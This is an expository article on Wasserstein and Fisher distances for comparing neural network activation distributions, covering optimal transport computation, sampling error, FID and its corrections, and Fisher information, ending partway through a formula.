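# Wasserstein and Fisher distances for comparing neural network activations

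## Why compare distributions of activations

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called the input's activation at that layer. The activations for a set of inputs form a cloud, and the way the cloud spreads out is the activation distribution. Researchers use two families of measures, Wasserstein distances and Fisher distances, to compare these clouds or to judge how much a move inside one of them matters. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other. Fisher distances are based on Fisher information, which measures how fast a probability distribution changes when its parameters change slightly.

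Most of this work belongs to interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally and how. Most researchers try simpler comparisons first. Whether Wasserstein and Fisher distances are worth the extra effort depends on what information the simpler comparisons discard and whether the network uses it.

### From a neuron to a next word

A neuron is the smallest part of a layer. It multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the products (a dot product), usually adds a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no constant, given the input (3, 1), outputs 2×3 − 1×1 = 5.

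Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the residual stream after any layer as the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added to it. Attention blocks carry information between token positions, and MLP blocks, which are layers of neurons, transform the vector at each position separately. Inside an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on one coordinate at a time, so it makes sense to study single neurons. The residual stream has no such special coordinates, and a meaningful quantity may lie along any direction in it, which is one reason to compare whole vectors.

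At the end, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into the next-token probability distribution by raising *e* to each one and dividing by the total. The usual measure of how much one such distribution *p* differs from another, *q*, is the KL divergence, the sum over all tokens of *p* × log(*p*/*q*). It is zero only when the two are equal, and it is not symmetric. If *p* is a 50/50 split and *q* is a 90/10 split, the KL divergence is 0.51, but swapping them gives 0.37.

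The covariance describes the shape of a cloud of activations around its average. It is a table that gives the variance of each coordinate and, for each pair of coordinates, how much they rise and fall together.

### What the usual comparisons lose

The obvious way to compare two single activations is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between them. Cosine similarity ignores the vectors' lengths and measures only the angle between them, with 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Both take little compute, but both can mislead because language model activations often have a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest, and these can dominate the result. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) removed such coordinates in nineteen text encoders and found that they caused the gap between cosine and rank-based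 measures.

*Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a more extreme case. It compared the final internal states of a Mamba model, a language model that carries a running state forward through the text, for ten sentences on unrelated subjects such as cats and quantum mechanics. The average cosine similarity between the states was 0.9999. Their raw values differed in the third or fourth decimal place, and averaging the same model's token outputs separated the sentences clearly. The near-perfect similarity therefore came from the choice of vector and measure, not from the model confusing the sentences.

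A single activation also gives little information about a network in general. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) raised this problem early. It took one activation from each of a million images passed through an image classifier, laid them out in two dimensions and averaged the ones that fell near each other. The resulting map still depended on which images were used, just as the results of any method that works from sampled activations depend on the inputs.

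The standard tool for comparing two sets of inputs is the difference of means, which is the average activation on one set minus the average on the other. The result is a direction that researchers can add to an activation to steer the model. But the difference of means ignores how activations spread around their average. The earlier neuron with weights 2 and −1 outputs 0, 1 and 5 on the inputs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), and it outputs 1, 2 and 3 on (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 1). Both means are 2, so the difference of means is zero, although the variance of the first set of outputs is seven times that of the second.

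Euclidean distance does not help much, because the outputs come in no natural order. Pairing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 5 with 3 gives a distance of about 2.4. List the second set backwards and it becomes 5.1. (A Wasserstein distance settles this by taking the cheapest pairing.)

For anything that reads activations linearly, almost nothing beyond the mean matters. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that if two classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor of the class beats a constant guess under any convex loss, including the usual training losses for classifiers. The converse also holds. To prove the first direction, note that the average of a convex loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction depends only on the average activation, which is the same for both classes,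 so always guessing that average prediction does at least as well as the predictor.

The guarantee is limited, because a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the means are equal, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. In the six-number example, a random output from the second set exceeds a random output from the first 61% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

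But networks are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts 4 from the first neuron's output and applies ReLU. It outputs 0, 0 and 1 on the first set, and 0 every time on the second. The first neuron's outputs on the two sets differed only in the shape of their distributions, but one layer later the means differ. Equal means at one layer are therefore poor evidence that a model treats two sets of inputs alike.

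### When the mean is enough

The mean is enough when the two distributions differ only by a shift, meaning that adding the same vector to every point of one gives the other. For example, adding 2 to outputs of 0, 1, 5 gives 2, 3, 7. In such cases the difference of means is the whole difference, and a more elaborate distance can only return the length of that vector, with more computation.

*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how often real activations come close to this. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the directions in which a set of activations varies strongly and shrinks the others. The paper fits conceptors to opposing sets of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and proves that the result splits exactly into an average of the two sets' own conceptors, a correction for the separation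 of the means, and a correction for the difference in covariance. The covariance correction is zero if and only if the two covariances are equal.

They then tested the pieces on five language models, with texts expressing sentiment, political stance and depression, by measuring how well each filter reproduced the difference of means in a held-out group of texts. Using both corrections gave the lowest error every time. The mean correction contributed more for sentiment in four of the five models, while the covariance correction contributed more for political stance in all five. In the smallest Gemma model, the covariance correction cut the error for political stance from 0.209 to 0.179, while the mean correction cut it only to 0.207.

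The target in this test was itself a difference of means, so the result shows that shape helps to preserve a contrast between averages, not that shape carries information of its own. When the task was to predict which side a text was on, features built from the mean correction alone beat features built from twenty directions in 25 of 30 conditions. For a plain classifier on concepts of this kind, the mean is probably most of what one needs.

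Covariance can also miss differences between distributions. The values −1 and 1 have mean 0 and variance 1, and so do the values −√2, 0, 0 and √2. Comparing the full distributions distinguishes them. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) tracked average activations through training, then examined the full distribution of magnitudes in the language model OLMo-2-1B because the mean could not show how that distribution was changing. The modified version of the model had fewer values near zero.

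### Spread and effect

A distance between activations can measure either how differently two sets of activations are distributed in the space or how much a difference in activation changes the model's output. These two quantities are easy to confuse.

Changes that move the logits equally far can have very different effects on the prediction. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which a model splits its prediction evenly between "cup" and "glass". If a change in the activation raises the logit of "cup" by 1 and lowers that of "glass" by 1, the split goes from 50/50 to about 88/12, a KL divergence of 0.43. The same two changes to the logits of a pair of tokens that the model considers very implausible hardly change the prediction. Raising every logit by the same amount does not change the probabilities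 at all.

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that two activations should count as close when they lead to similar output distributions, and that there is little reason to expect Euclidean geometry to have this property. Their mathematics applies directly only to vectors that feed a softmax, such as the last activation before the next-token distribution, because activations in earlier layers go through more computation before the output.

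Wasserstein distances compare how two sets of activations are spread out. The Fisher-Rao distance, which is the length of the shortest path between two distributions in the same family, also compares spread when researchers fit those distributions to activations. The pullback Fisher metric instead measures a small change in an activation by how much it changes the model's output distribution.

### Distributions as the object of study

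Some people go further and argue that interpretability should be about distributions. Tristan Trim's essay *Zoom Out* calls the dominant picture, in which a network consists of features (meaningful units, such as a curve detector) wired together into circuits, natural but incorrect. Trim instead considers a network that labels images as cats or dogs. All possible cat images form a distribution in the space of images, as do all possible dog images, and ambiguous pictures lie where the two meet. Each layer rotates, shifts, scales and skews the space, then its nonlinear function squashes part of it, along with the distributions inside. After enough layers, cats sit near one point in the output space and dogs near another. Understanding the network would mean understanding what each intermediate space represents and what each layer does to the distributions in it.

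Position therefore matters more than direction. If (1, 0) in the output space represents "cat", (10, 0) may not represent something ten times as cat-like. Training may never have constrained that region, so what lands there depends on the data and on incidental details of training. This makes it risky to extend a difference of means far beyond the data that produced it.

The six-number example fits the picture well, since its second neuron squashed one set flat and left the other with a point sticking out. But the essay offers no experiments to support its proposal, and Trim says that it may turn out better or worse than the standard view. When Trim wrote the essay, it drew on hands-on experience with simple and convolutional networks, and how well the proposal carries over to transformers was an open question. In the discussion of a January 2026 follow-up, *Semantic Topological Spaces*,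 Trim concedes having no formal definition of the spaces involved.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide firmer support for the general idea in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained diffusion models, which are best known for generating images, on one billion residual stream activations. They did this because the usual tools assume a particular structure in advance, whereas a generative model can learn the distribution as it is. The better these models fitted the activations, the more useful they were in later tasks. So researchers can learn and use the distribution of activations, but this result doesn't establish Trim's stronger claim that the distribution is the right level of explanation.

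*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raises the most serious objection. It argues that studying a layer's activations in isolation is likely to reveal features of the activations rather than the features that the model uses in its computations, which are the ones we want. Its simplest example is a network that takes two numbers as input. In the data, the two numbers always fall on a complicated curve, but the network has not learned this and treats them as independent. Anyone who studies its activations will find the curve and think it is important.

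In another of the essay's examples, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that reconstruct activations from a few active units at a time. One with four units will learn a unit for each combination of colour and shape, because that needs one active unit per object instead of two. The activations are the same under either description, so only the computation in later layers shows that the model uses colour and shape as separate variables.

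*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives some empirical support for the worry with the finding in its title. The metrics score how well a written explanation of a feature matches the inputs that activate it. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a good score for one presumably reflects structure in the input text.

One reader of the Apollo essay replied that the problem is largely solvable if researchers consider how a feature affects the output. The response was that this concedes the point, because it uses information from outside the activations. In the same discussion, an author agreed that the essay was "not a knockdown argument".

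The objection applies to spread. A large Wasserstein distance between two sets of activations shows that the activations differ, but the inputs may differ in ways that the rest of the network ignores. That may not matter for some purposes, such as flagging unusual inputs, where features of the activations might be enough. But the essay warns that even monitoring can go wrong if what it tracks has no clean causal link to the model's computation.

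The essay's objection mostly doesn't apply to measures of effect, because they include the later computation that the essay says is missing. In the essay's toy network, ten neurons together approximate the square of a number, and the output is one weighted sum of the ten. A measure of spread counts movement in all ten dimensions, while a measure of effect assigns zero to movement within the nine that leave the weighted sum unchanged.

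## Wasserstein distance: definition, computation and cost

In 1781 the mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with the least effort. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) builds the Wasserstein distance from this problem. To compare two clouds of activations, we treat the first as the sand, with a mass of 1/*n* at each of its *n* points, and the second as the ditch. We then look for the way to turn the first cloud into the second with the least effort.

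### Transport plans

Monge wanted a rule that sends all the sand at one place to a single other place. No such rule exists if, for example, all the sand starts at 0 and must end up half at −1 and half at 1, because the sand at 0 has to split. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich allowed splitting by replacing the rule with a transport plan. This is a table with a row for each point of the first distribution and a column for each point of the second. Each entry is the amount of mass that travels from the row's point to the column's point. No entry is negative, each row adds up to the mass its point starts with, and each column adds up to the mass its point must receive.

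A plan's total is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the distance its mass travels. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is the smallest total any plan can achieve. The order-2 distance uses squared distances and takes the square root of the smallest total. It is never smaller than the order-1 distance, and outliers affect it more because squaring gives long distances more weight. Both are metrics, meaning that they are zero only for identical distributions, have the same value in both directions, and obey the triangle inequality (a detour through a third distribution is never shorter).

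If two clouds have the same number of points, at least one optimal plan moves each point whole to a single point in the other cloud, so the problem reduces to finding the best one-to-one pairing.

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the points are, which many other measures ignore. Between two single points, it equals the Euclidean distance. Total variation, which measures the mass on which two distributions disagree, is the same for two single points 0.001 apart as for two points 1,000 apart. KL divergence is infinite between two samples with no points in common, and two samples of activations almost never share a point.

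The order-1 distance can also be described using 1-Lipschitz functions, whose output never changes by more than their input moves. Chewi and colleagues explain that the distance is at most ε exactly when no 1-Lipschitz function has averages on the two distributions that differ by more than ε. A ReLU neuron whose weight vector has length 1 is 1-Lipschitz, so if two activation distributions are 0.1 apart, the average outputs of any such neuron in the next layer differ by at most 0.1. A large distance does not guarantee a large difference in the next layer, because the function whose averages differ most may be one that the network never computes.

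*Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026), which applies the order-1 distance to the hidden states of language models, uses the same fact to prove that the distance is never smaller than the distance between the means. The squared order-2 distance equals the squared distance between the means plus the squared order-2 distance between the two clouds after centring both. This holds because shifting one cloud changes the mean squared distance of every plan by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. It would be good if more papers that report an order-2 distance also reported how much of its square comes from the means.

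### Sorting in one dimension

On a line, the optimal plan is to sort both sets and pair them in order. In the earlier example, a neuron outputs 0, 1 and 5 on one set of inputs and 1, 2 and 3 on another. The plan moves 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 5 to 3, which are distances of 1, 1 and 2. The order-1 distance is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3. The order-2 distance is the square root of (1 + 1 + 4)/3, which is √2, or about 1.41.

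The order-1 distance also equals the area between two curves, one for each set, that give the fraction of the set at or below each value *t*. Here the gap between the curves is 1/3 from 0 to 2, zero from 2 to 3, and 1/3 from 3 to 5, so the area is 4/3. This method also works for sets of different sizes.

In that example, the neuron in the next layer has average outputs of 1/3 and 0 on the two sets, a difference well below the limit of 4/3.

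The optimal order-1 plan may not be unique. Sending 1 to 1, 0 to 2 and 5 to 3 also gives an average distance of 4/3. The average squared distance is 8/3 for this plan and 2 for the sorted plan, so the sorted plan is better under order 2. Uniqueness matters when researchers want to interpret which points a plan matches as well as the distance.

### The formula for two Gaussians

In more than one dimension there is no order to sort by, but Gaussian distributions have an exact formula. If the means are μ₁ and μ₂ and the covariances are *A* and *B*, the squared order-2 distance is

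‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(*A* + *B* − 2(*A*^½ *B* *A*^½)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and the power ½ is a matrix square root. In one dimension this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Two Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations 1 and 3 are therefore 2 apart. The cheapest plan triples every value's distance from the mean, so a value *x* above the mean moves by 2*x*, and the root-mean-square of those moves is 2. The difference of means is zero.

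For distributions that are not Gaussian, the formula gives only a lower limit on the order-2 distance. In one dimension, the mean squared distance moved under any plan is the squared difference of means, plus the two variances, minus twice the plan's covariance between starting points and end points. That covariance can't exceed the product of the standard deviations, so no plan can give a distance below the formula's value. In the six-number example, the formula gives 1.34, close to the true distance of 1.41. But for the earlier values −1 and 1 against −√2, 0, 0 and √2, the formula gives 0, while the true distance, found by sorting, is 0.77.

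### Algorithms for many samples

The standard Hungarian algorithm finds the exact best pairing of two sets of *n* points in time that grows roughly as *n*³, so doubling *n* makes it take about eight times as long.

Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, found a faster approximation at a time when exact solvers became prohibitively slow beyond a few hundred points. The method adds an entropy term, weighted by ε, that favors plans that spread mass over many entries. The best plan is then a table of exp(−cost/ε) for every pair of points, with each row and each column multiplied by some number. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds those numbers by alternately rescaling the rows and the columns to the right totals. Each rescaling slightly disturbs the other totals, so the algorithm repeats until both are right. Cuturi reported that it ran several orders of magnitude faster than transport solvers.

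*Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) later proved that Sinkhorn iteration approximates the true transport cost in time nearly proportional to the size of the cost table, which has *n*² entries for *n* samples. *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) reports that the running time grows as *n*² log *n*.

The entropy term changes the computed cost, though. Suppose a distribution has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and we compare it with itself using squared distances. The true cost is 0. With ε = 1, the best plan moves 27% of the mass to the other point, at a cost of 0.27. With ε = 0.1, the cost is below 0.0001, but a smaller ε needs more rounds of rescaling.

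A common correction is the Sinkhorn divergence, which subtracts half of each distribution's regularised cost against itself. As ε grows without limit, the divergence approaches the squared distance between the two means, so ε controls where it falls between full transport and a comparison of means. With a large ε, the result may contain little information beyond the difference in means.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a typical use, compares embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) of human-written and generated biographies with an entropy-regularised order-2 distance. Its formula includes the entropy term in the reported value. With that term included, the two-point example at ε = 1 gives about −2, which has no real square root. Sinkhorn values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same ε and the same convention for the entropy term.

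Sliced distances avoid the cost table. They project every point onto a random direction, sort the two sets of projections, pair them in order, and average the squared distances over many directions. In *MIND*, Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that between 100 and 1,000 directions were enough for 2,048-dimensional activations. The time per direction grows as *n* log *n*, and the directions can be processed in parallel. If the sliced distance over all directions is zero, the distributions are equal, whereas the Gaussian formula can give zero for different distributions.

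Averaging over directions also makes the distance smaller. A shift of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions has an average squared length of 1/4,096 when projected onto a random direction, so the sliced order-2 distance is 1/64. Berthet and colleagues multiply their squared distance by three times the dimension, partly to bring it near the scale of an older score. *SOL* (2026), which compares collections of texts using a language model's hidden states, multiplies its distance by the square root of the dimension.

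Rescaling can't help when the difference is in the shape of a single neuron's outputs, because a random direction gives that neuron a weight of only about 1/64 and mixes it with thousands of others. If researchers know which neuron they care about, sorting its outputs directly takes less computation and is far more sensitive.

### Memory for 10,000 activations

Suppose we want to compare two sets of 10,000 activations, where each activation has 4,096 coordinates stored in 4 bytes each. Each set takes 10,000 × 4,096 × 4 bytes, or about 164 MB. The extra memory needed to compare them depends on the method.

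| Method | Time grows as | Extra memory | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pairing | *n*³ | 400 MB for the cost table | The distance between the two samples |
| Sinkhorn | *n*² log *n* | 400 MB for the cost table | A smoothed version of that distance |
| Sliced, 1,000 directions | *n* log *n* per direction, plus the projections | 96 MB for directions and projections | An average over lines |
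| Gaussian formula | *nd*² + *d*³ | 134 MB for two covariances | A distance between means and covariances |

All of these fit in a modern GPU's memory. Time is a bigger obstacle for the exact method, since *n*³ is a trillion steps, against about 70 billion for *d*³. At 100,000 samples, the cost matrix grows a hundredfold to 40 GB, while the two covariances still take 134 MB. A hundred texts of a thousand tokens are enough to reach that many samples, since every token has its own activation. The sliced method can use less memory than the table shows by processing its directions in small batches.

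A faster or more exact solver only helps up to a point. Peyré (2025) warns in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that numerical approximation cannot be separated from statistical error. Solving the transport problem to six digits is pointless if a new sample would change the first digit.

### Why two samples of one distribution look different

Two samples from the same distribution differ, so the Wasserstein distance between them is above zero. In one dimension, this distance typically shrinks as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the sample size. In *d* dimensions, it shrinks only as *n*^(−1/*d*) for any distribution that has a density. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) proves that this rate is exact for the order-1 distance in high dimension. Halving the distance takes 4 times as many samples in one dimension and 1,024 times as many in ten.

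*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) explains why *n* sampled points approximate a distribution poorly in Wasserstein distance when the dimension *d* is high. The number of balls of radius *r* needed to cover the distribution grows as (1/*r*)^*d*, so unless *n* is enormous, small balls around the sampled points miss much of the mass, which has to travel at least *r* to reach any of those points. Estimating the distance between two different distributions is not much easier. *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* (2022) reports that the error for order 2 shrinks as *n*^(−2/*d*) in five or more dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions takes 32 times as many samples.

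In as many dimensions as a language model's activations have, sampling error can be much larger than the difference being measured. Consider two samples of 10,000 points from the same Gaussian, which has 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1. Two random points are about 90 apart, and even the nearest of 10,000 candidates is about 87 away, so the order-2 Wasserstein distance between the samples is between 87 and 91, although the true distance is 0. Shifting the second sample by a vector of length 10 adds about 100 to the squared distance, which raises the distance by less than 1. The same shift raises the distance between the sample means from about 0.9 to about 10, so comparing means works much better for a plain shift like this one.

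Real activations are usually less extreme because most of their variance lies in far fewer than 4,096 directions, and the convergence rate depends on the data's effective dimension. But tokens from the same text are not independent, so 10,000 of them carry less information than 10,000 independent samples would.

Researchers can always measure a same-distribution baseline by splitting one set of activations in half at random and computing the distance between the halves. They can then compare this baseline with the distance of interest. Both calculations should use the same number of samples, since the baseline changes with sample size.

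*UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models produce random numbers from a given distribution, adjusts the order-1 Wasserstein distance for chance differences between samples. It pools the two samples, splits the pool at random 999 times, and computes the distance for each split. It subtracts the mean of these distances from the observed distance and divides the result by their standard deviation. The score is near zero when the observed difference is no bigger than expected by chance.

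The six-number example fails this test. Counting the two 1s separately, there are ten ways to split 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 into two sets of three. The average order-1 distance over these splits is 5/3, and no split gives less than the observed 4/3. Three outputs per set are too few to show that the neuron behaves differently on the two sets of inputs.

Sliced distances largely avoid the problem of high dimension because they compare one-dimensional projections. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) studies convergence rates that do not depend on the dimension, including for samples drawn sequentially from a random process. *SOL* treats each text as a cloud of token vectors and a collection of texts as a distribution over clouds, then slices twice, first the vectors and then the resulting one-dimensional distributions. Its error bound has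 one part that falls as *n*^(−1/4), where *n* is the number of texts, and another that falls as the number of random projections grows. The first part shrinks slowly, since halving it takes 16 times as many texts, but the exponent does not depend on the model's size. Sliced distances also need a baseline, although it will be much smaller.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance

Some alternatives compare distributions without transporting anything. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are, such as exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/σ). It adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. Energy distance uses plain distances instead. It is twice the average distance between the sets minus the average distance within each, which gives 8/9 for the six-number example. *Controlling Wasserstein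 Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning* (2021) notes that the Wasserstein distance suffers from the curse of dimensionality while MMD does not. But MMD needs a table of all *n*² similarities, like Sinkhorn, and its results depend on the choice of bandwidth σ. If σ is too small, nearly all pairs of points have similarity close to zero, and if it is too large, MMD measures little more than the difference of means. Neither MMD nor energy distance provides a transport plan, so neither shows which activations correspond to which, or how to move one set onto the other to edit a model's activations.

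### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The best-known use of a Wasserstein distance on activations is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) to score image generators. To compute it, researchers run a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image classifier, and record 2,048 activations for each image. They then compute the mean and covariance of each set's activations and apply the Gaussian formula without the final square root. A lower score means that the generated images are closer to the real ones.

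Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the name "Fréchet distance" to a 1957 paper in which Maurice Fréchet studied a distance between probability distributions that Paul Lévy had proposed.

Heusel and colleagues tested the FID by adding increasing amounts of noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and salt-and-pepper specks to images, and by mixing increasing numbers of unrelated pictures into a set of faces. The FID rose steadily with the level of damage in every test. It also has a clear advantage over the previous standard, the Inception Score, because it compares generated images with real ones.

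#### What the Gaussian assumption hides

Inception activations are not Gaussian. Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, projected them onto 1,000 random directions and ran a normality test on each projection. The average *p*-value was about 10⁻⁵⁸ for photographs from ImageNet, Inception's training dataset. For activations from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, the average *p*-value was 0.09. Random projections of high-dimensional data tend to look more Gaussian than the data do, so this result doesn't establish that CLIP activations are Gaussian.

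A Gaussian fit keeps only the mean and covariance, and KL divergence has the same weakness when one of the two distributions is Gaussian. *Measuring Distribution Distances* (Fuge, 2025) shows that the Gaussian that minimizes the usual KL divergence has the target's mean and variance, whether the target is flat or has two separate peaks.

Berthet and colleagues turned this into an attack. For any target distribution, they construct a small set of points with the same mean and covariance, so its FID from the target is zero. The set has two points for each direction in which the target varies, one on either side of the mean. They then changed the pixels of 4,096 copies of a single image, too slightly for people to see, so that the copies' activations moved towards these points. The FID fell to 11% of its original value, a score that used only the means fell to 3%, and MMD fell to 12%. The sliced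 Wasserstein distance was more robust but still fell to 31%.

How much this matters in ordinary use is less clear. Betzalel and colleagues sampled 100,000 images from Image-GPT, a generator that gives the exact probability of each image, to measure the KL divergence of other generators trained on those images. They then checked whether common scores ranked the generators in the same order as the KL divergence, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical rankings. The FID reached 0.70, and a version of MMD on the same activations, which makes no Gaussian assumption, reached 0.78. FID∞, which keeps the Gaussian assumption but corrects for sample size, scored highest at 0.81. In that test at least, correcting for sample size improved the ranking more than dropping the Gaussian assumption did.

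#### How sample size biases the score

The usual FID estimate plugs the sample means and covariances into the formula. A covariance matrix for 2,048 coordinates has about two million distinct entries. Random errors in these entries look like a real difference between the distributions, so the estimate is too high on average. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, prove that for Gaussian data the bias can be as large as a constant times *d*²/*n*, where *d* is the number of coordinates and *n* is the number of samples. At 4,096 coordinates, a common size for a language model's activations, a researcher would need four times as many samples as at 2,048 to keep *d*²/*n* the same.

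*HistoFID* (2026), a study of how to score generated pathology images, points out that the bias depends on the generator, so it can change the order in which two generators rank for reasons unrelated to image quality. The study addresses this by matching the sample sizes of each comparison and its reference. Chen and colleagues cite a constructed case with exactly Gaussian data in 2,048 dimensions, where scores from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order.

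FID∞ removes most of the bias, the main part of which is an unknown constant divided by the sample size *n*. It doubles the FID computed on two thirds of the sample and subtracts the FID of the other third. The constant cancels because 2 × 3/(2*n*) − 3/*n* = 0. Chen and colleagues extend this method in VALE, which uses more subsamples to cancel further terms of the bias and chooses the weights to keep the noise low. Their other estimator, RTD, takes a rough covariance from a pilot sample, then estimates each remaining term of the error from separate batches of data. The number of samples it needs grows only in proportion to the dimension, and they prove that no estimator can do better.

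The estimators were tested on images from seven generators, with the RTD estimate from 300,000 images taken as the true score. The table gives the average error with Inception activations.

| Estimator | Samples needed for a fixed error grow as | Error with 10,000 images | Error with 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual FID | *d*² | 3.588 | 0.629 |
| FID∞ | *d*^(3/2) | 0.211 | 0.135 |
| VALE, second order | *d*^(4/3) | 0.137 | 0.105 |
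| RTD | *d* | 101.592 | 0.079 |

At 50,000 images, RTD had the lowest Inception error whether the reference came from RTD itself, FID∞ or the usual estimate, so its lead did not depend on using RTD to judge itself. The result at 10,000 images shows that a method can be optimal as the sample grows but useless on a small one. The pilot sample was presumably too small to give a usable covariance. Chen and colleagues recommend RTD at 50,000 images and second-order VALE at 10,000. All the estimators ran in about two seconds or less, which is negligible next to the time it takes to generate the images.

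In a harder test, on artificial Gaussians in 5,000 dimensions with 100,000 samples, the true FID was 5. The usual estimate averaged 37.9, the first-order correction averaged −9.1, which is impossible for a squared distance, and RTD averaged 4.9. All these corrections make the FID more accurate, but it still depends only on the mean and covariance.

#### MIND, the sliced alternative

The Monge Inception Distance (MIND), from Berthet and colleagues at Google DeepMind, keeps the Inception activations but replaces FID's Gaussian formula with a sliced order-2 Wasserstein distance. MIND on 5,000 images agreed closely with FID on 50,000 during the training of an image generator, especially in the later stages. It took less than a hundredth of the time to compute and used less than a tenth of the memory.

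Berthet and colleagues also included a same-distribution baseline in their tests. They drew two samples of real images and one of generated images, and counted how often the distance between the two real samples was at least as large as the distance between real and generated ones. MIND reliably separated the two cases with 5,000 images, whereas the FID needed more than 10,000.

MIND, MMD and a sliced version of the FID performed about equally at ordering five stages of a generator's training. MMD also matched MIND at detecting blur, added squares and foreign images with 5,000 or more images, and the FID did worse than both. So most of the gain in accuracy came from avoiding a large covariance matrix, which MMD does as well. Compared with MMD, MIND uses less memory, has no bandwidth to choose, and better resists the copied-image attack. MIND was compared with the usual FID estimate but not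 with VALE or RTD, which came out later the same year, so its advantage in sample size over a corrected FID is probably smaller than tenfold.

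## Fisher information: two distances and their cost

The Fisher-Rao distance and the pullback Fisher metric both start from Fisher information, which reflects how easily samples would tell two nearby distributions apart.

Fisher information, *F*, is defined for a family of distributions with an adjustable parameter θ, such as a coin that lands heads with probability θ. The score of an outcome is the slope of its log-probability as θ changes. For the coin, the score is 1/θ for heads and −1/(1 − θ) for tails. The average score is always zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 for every θ. *F* is the variance of the score, or its covariance matrix if there are several parameters. For the coin it is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. The biased coin has the larger value because going from 99% to 99.5% halves the expected number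 of tails, while going from 50% to 50.5% is hard to notice.

KL divergence between the distribution at θ and the one at θ + δ is the average drop in log-probability, over outcomes drawn from the first. Expand that drop in powers of δ. The linear term is minus the score times δ, which averages to zero. The quadratic term contains the second derivative of the log-probability, whose average is −*F*. What remains is

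KL ≈ ½ δᵀ*F*δ.

Grosse (2013), in *Fisher information*, prefers to start from this relation and treats *F* as the second derivative of KL divergence. Both directions of the divergence have the same second derivative where the two distributions are equal, so KL is nearly symmetric for small changes. Between a 50/50 coin and a 51/49 coin, KL is 0.0002 in both directions, as the formula predicts. Between 50/50 and 90/10, the formula gives 0.32 with the fair coin's *F*, but the true values are 0.51 and 0.37, depending on the direction.

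The phrase "Fisher distance" is ambiguous because statisticians have named several quantities after Ronald Fisher. *Random matrix-improved estimation of covariance matrix distances* (2018) uses it for a distance between two covariance matrices. Other people use it to mean the Fisher ratio from linear discriminant analysis, which divides the spread between classes by the spread within them. With two classes and one number per input, that ratio is the squared difference of means divided by the sum of the variances, so it is zero in the six-number neuron example, where the two means are equal.

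### Fisher-Rao distance between fitted distributions

To compute the Fisher-Rao distance between two sets of activations, researchers first fit a distribution, usually a Gaussian, to each set. Gaussians form a space whose coordinates are the mean and covariance. A small step δ in this space has length √(δᵀFδ), where F is the Fisher information matrix, and the Fisher-Rao distance is the length of the shortest path from one Gaussian to the other. *Supervised Quadratic Feature Analysis* (Herrera-Esposito and Burge, 2025) describes this distance as accumulated discriminability, because the length of each step reflects how easily the Gaussians at its two ends can be told apart from samples.

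In one dimension, changing the standard deviation σ by a small amount dσ is a step of length √2 dσ/σ. Adding up these steps from σ = 1 to σ = 3 gives √2 × ln 3, or about 1.55. In more dimensions, the distance between two Gaussians with the same mean and covariances *A* and *B* is

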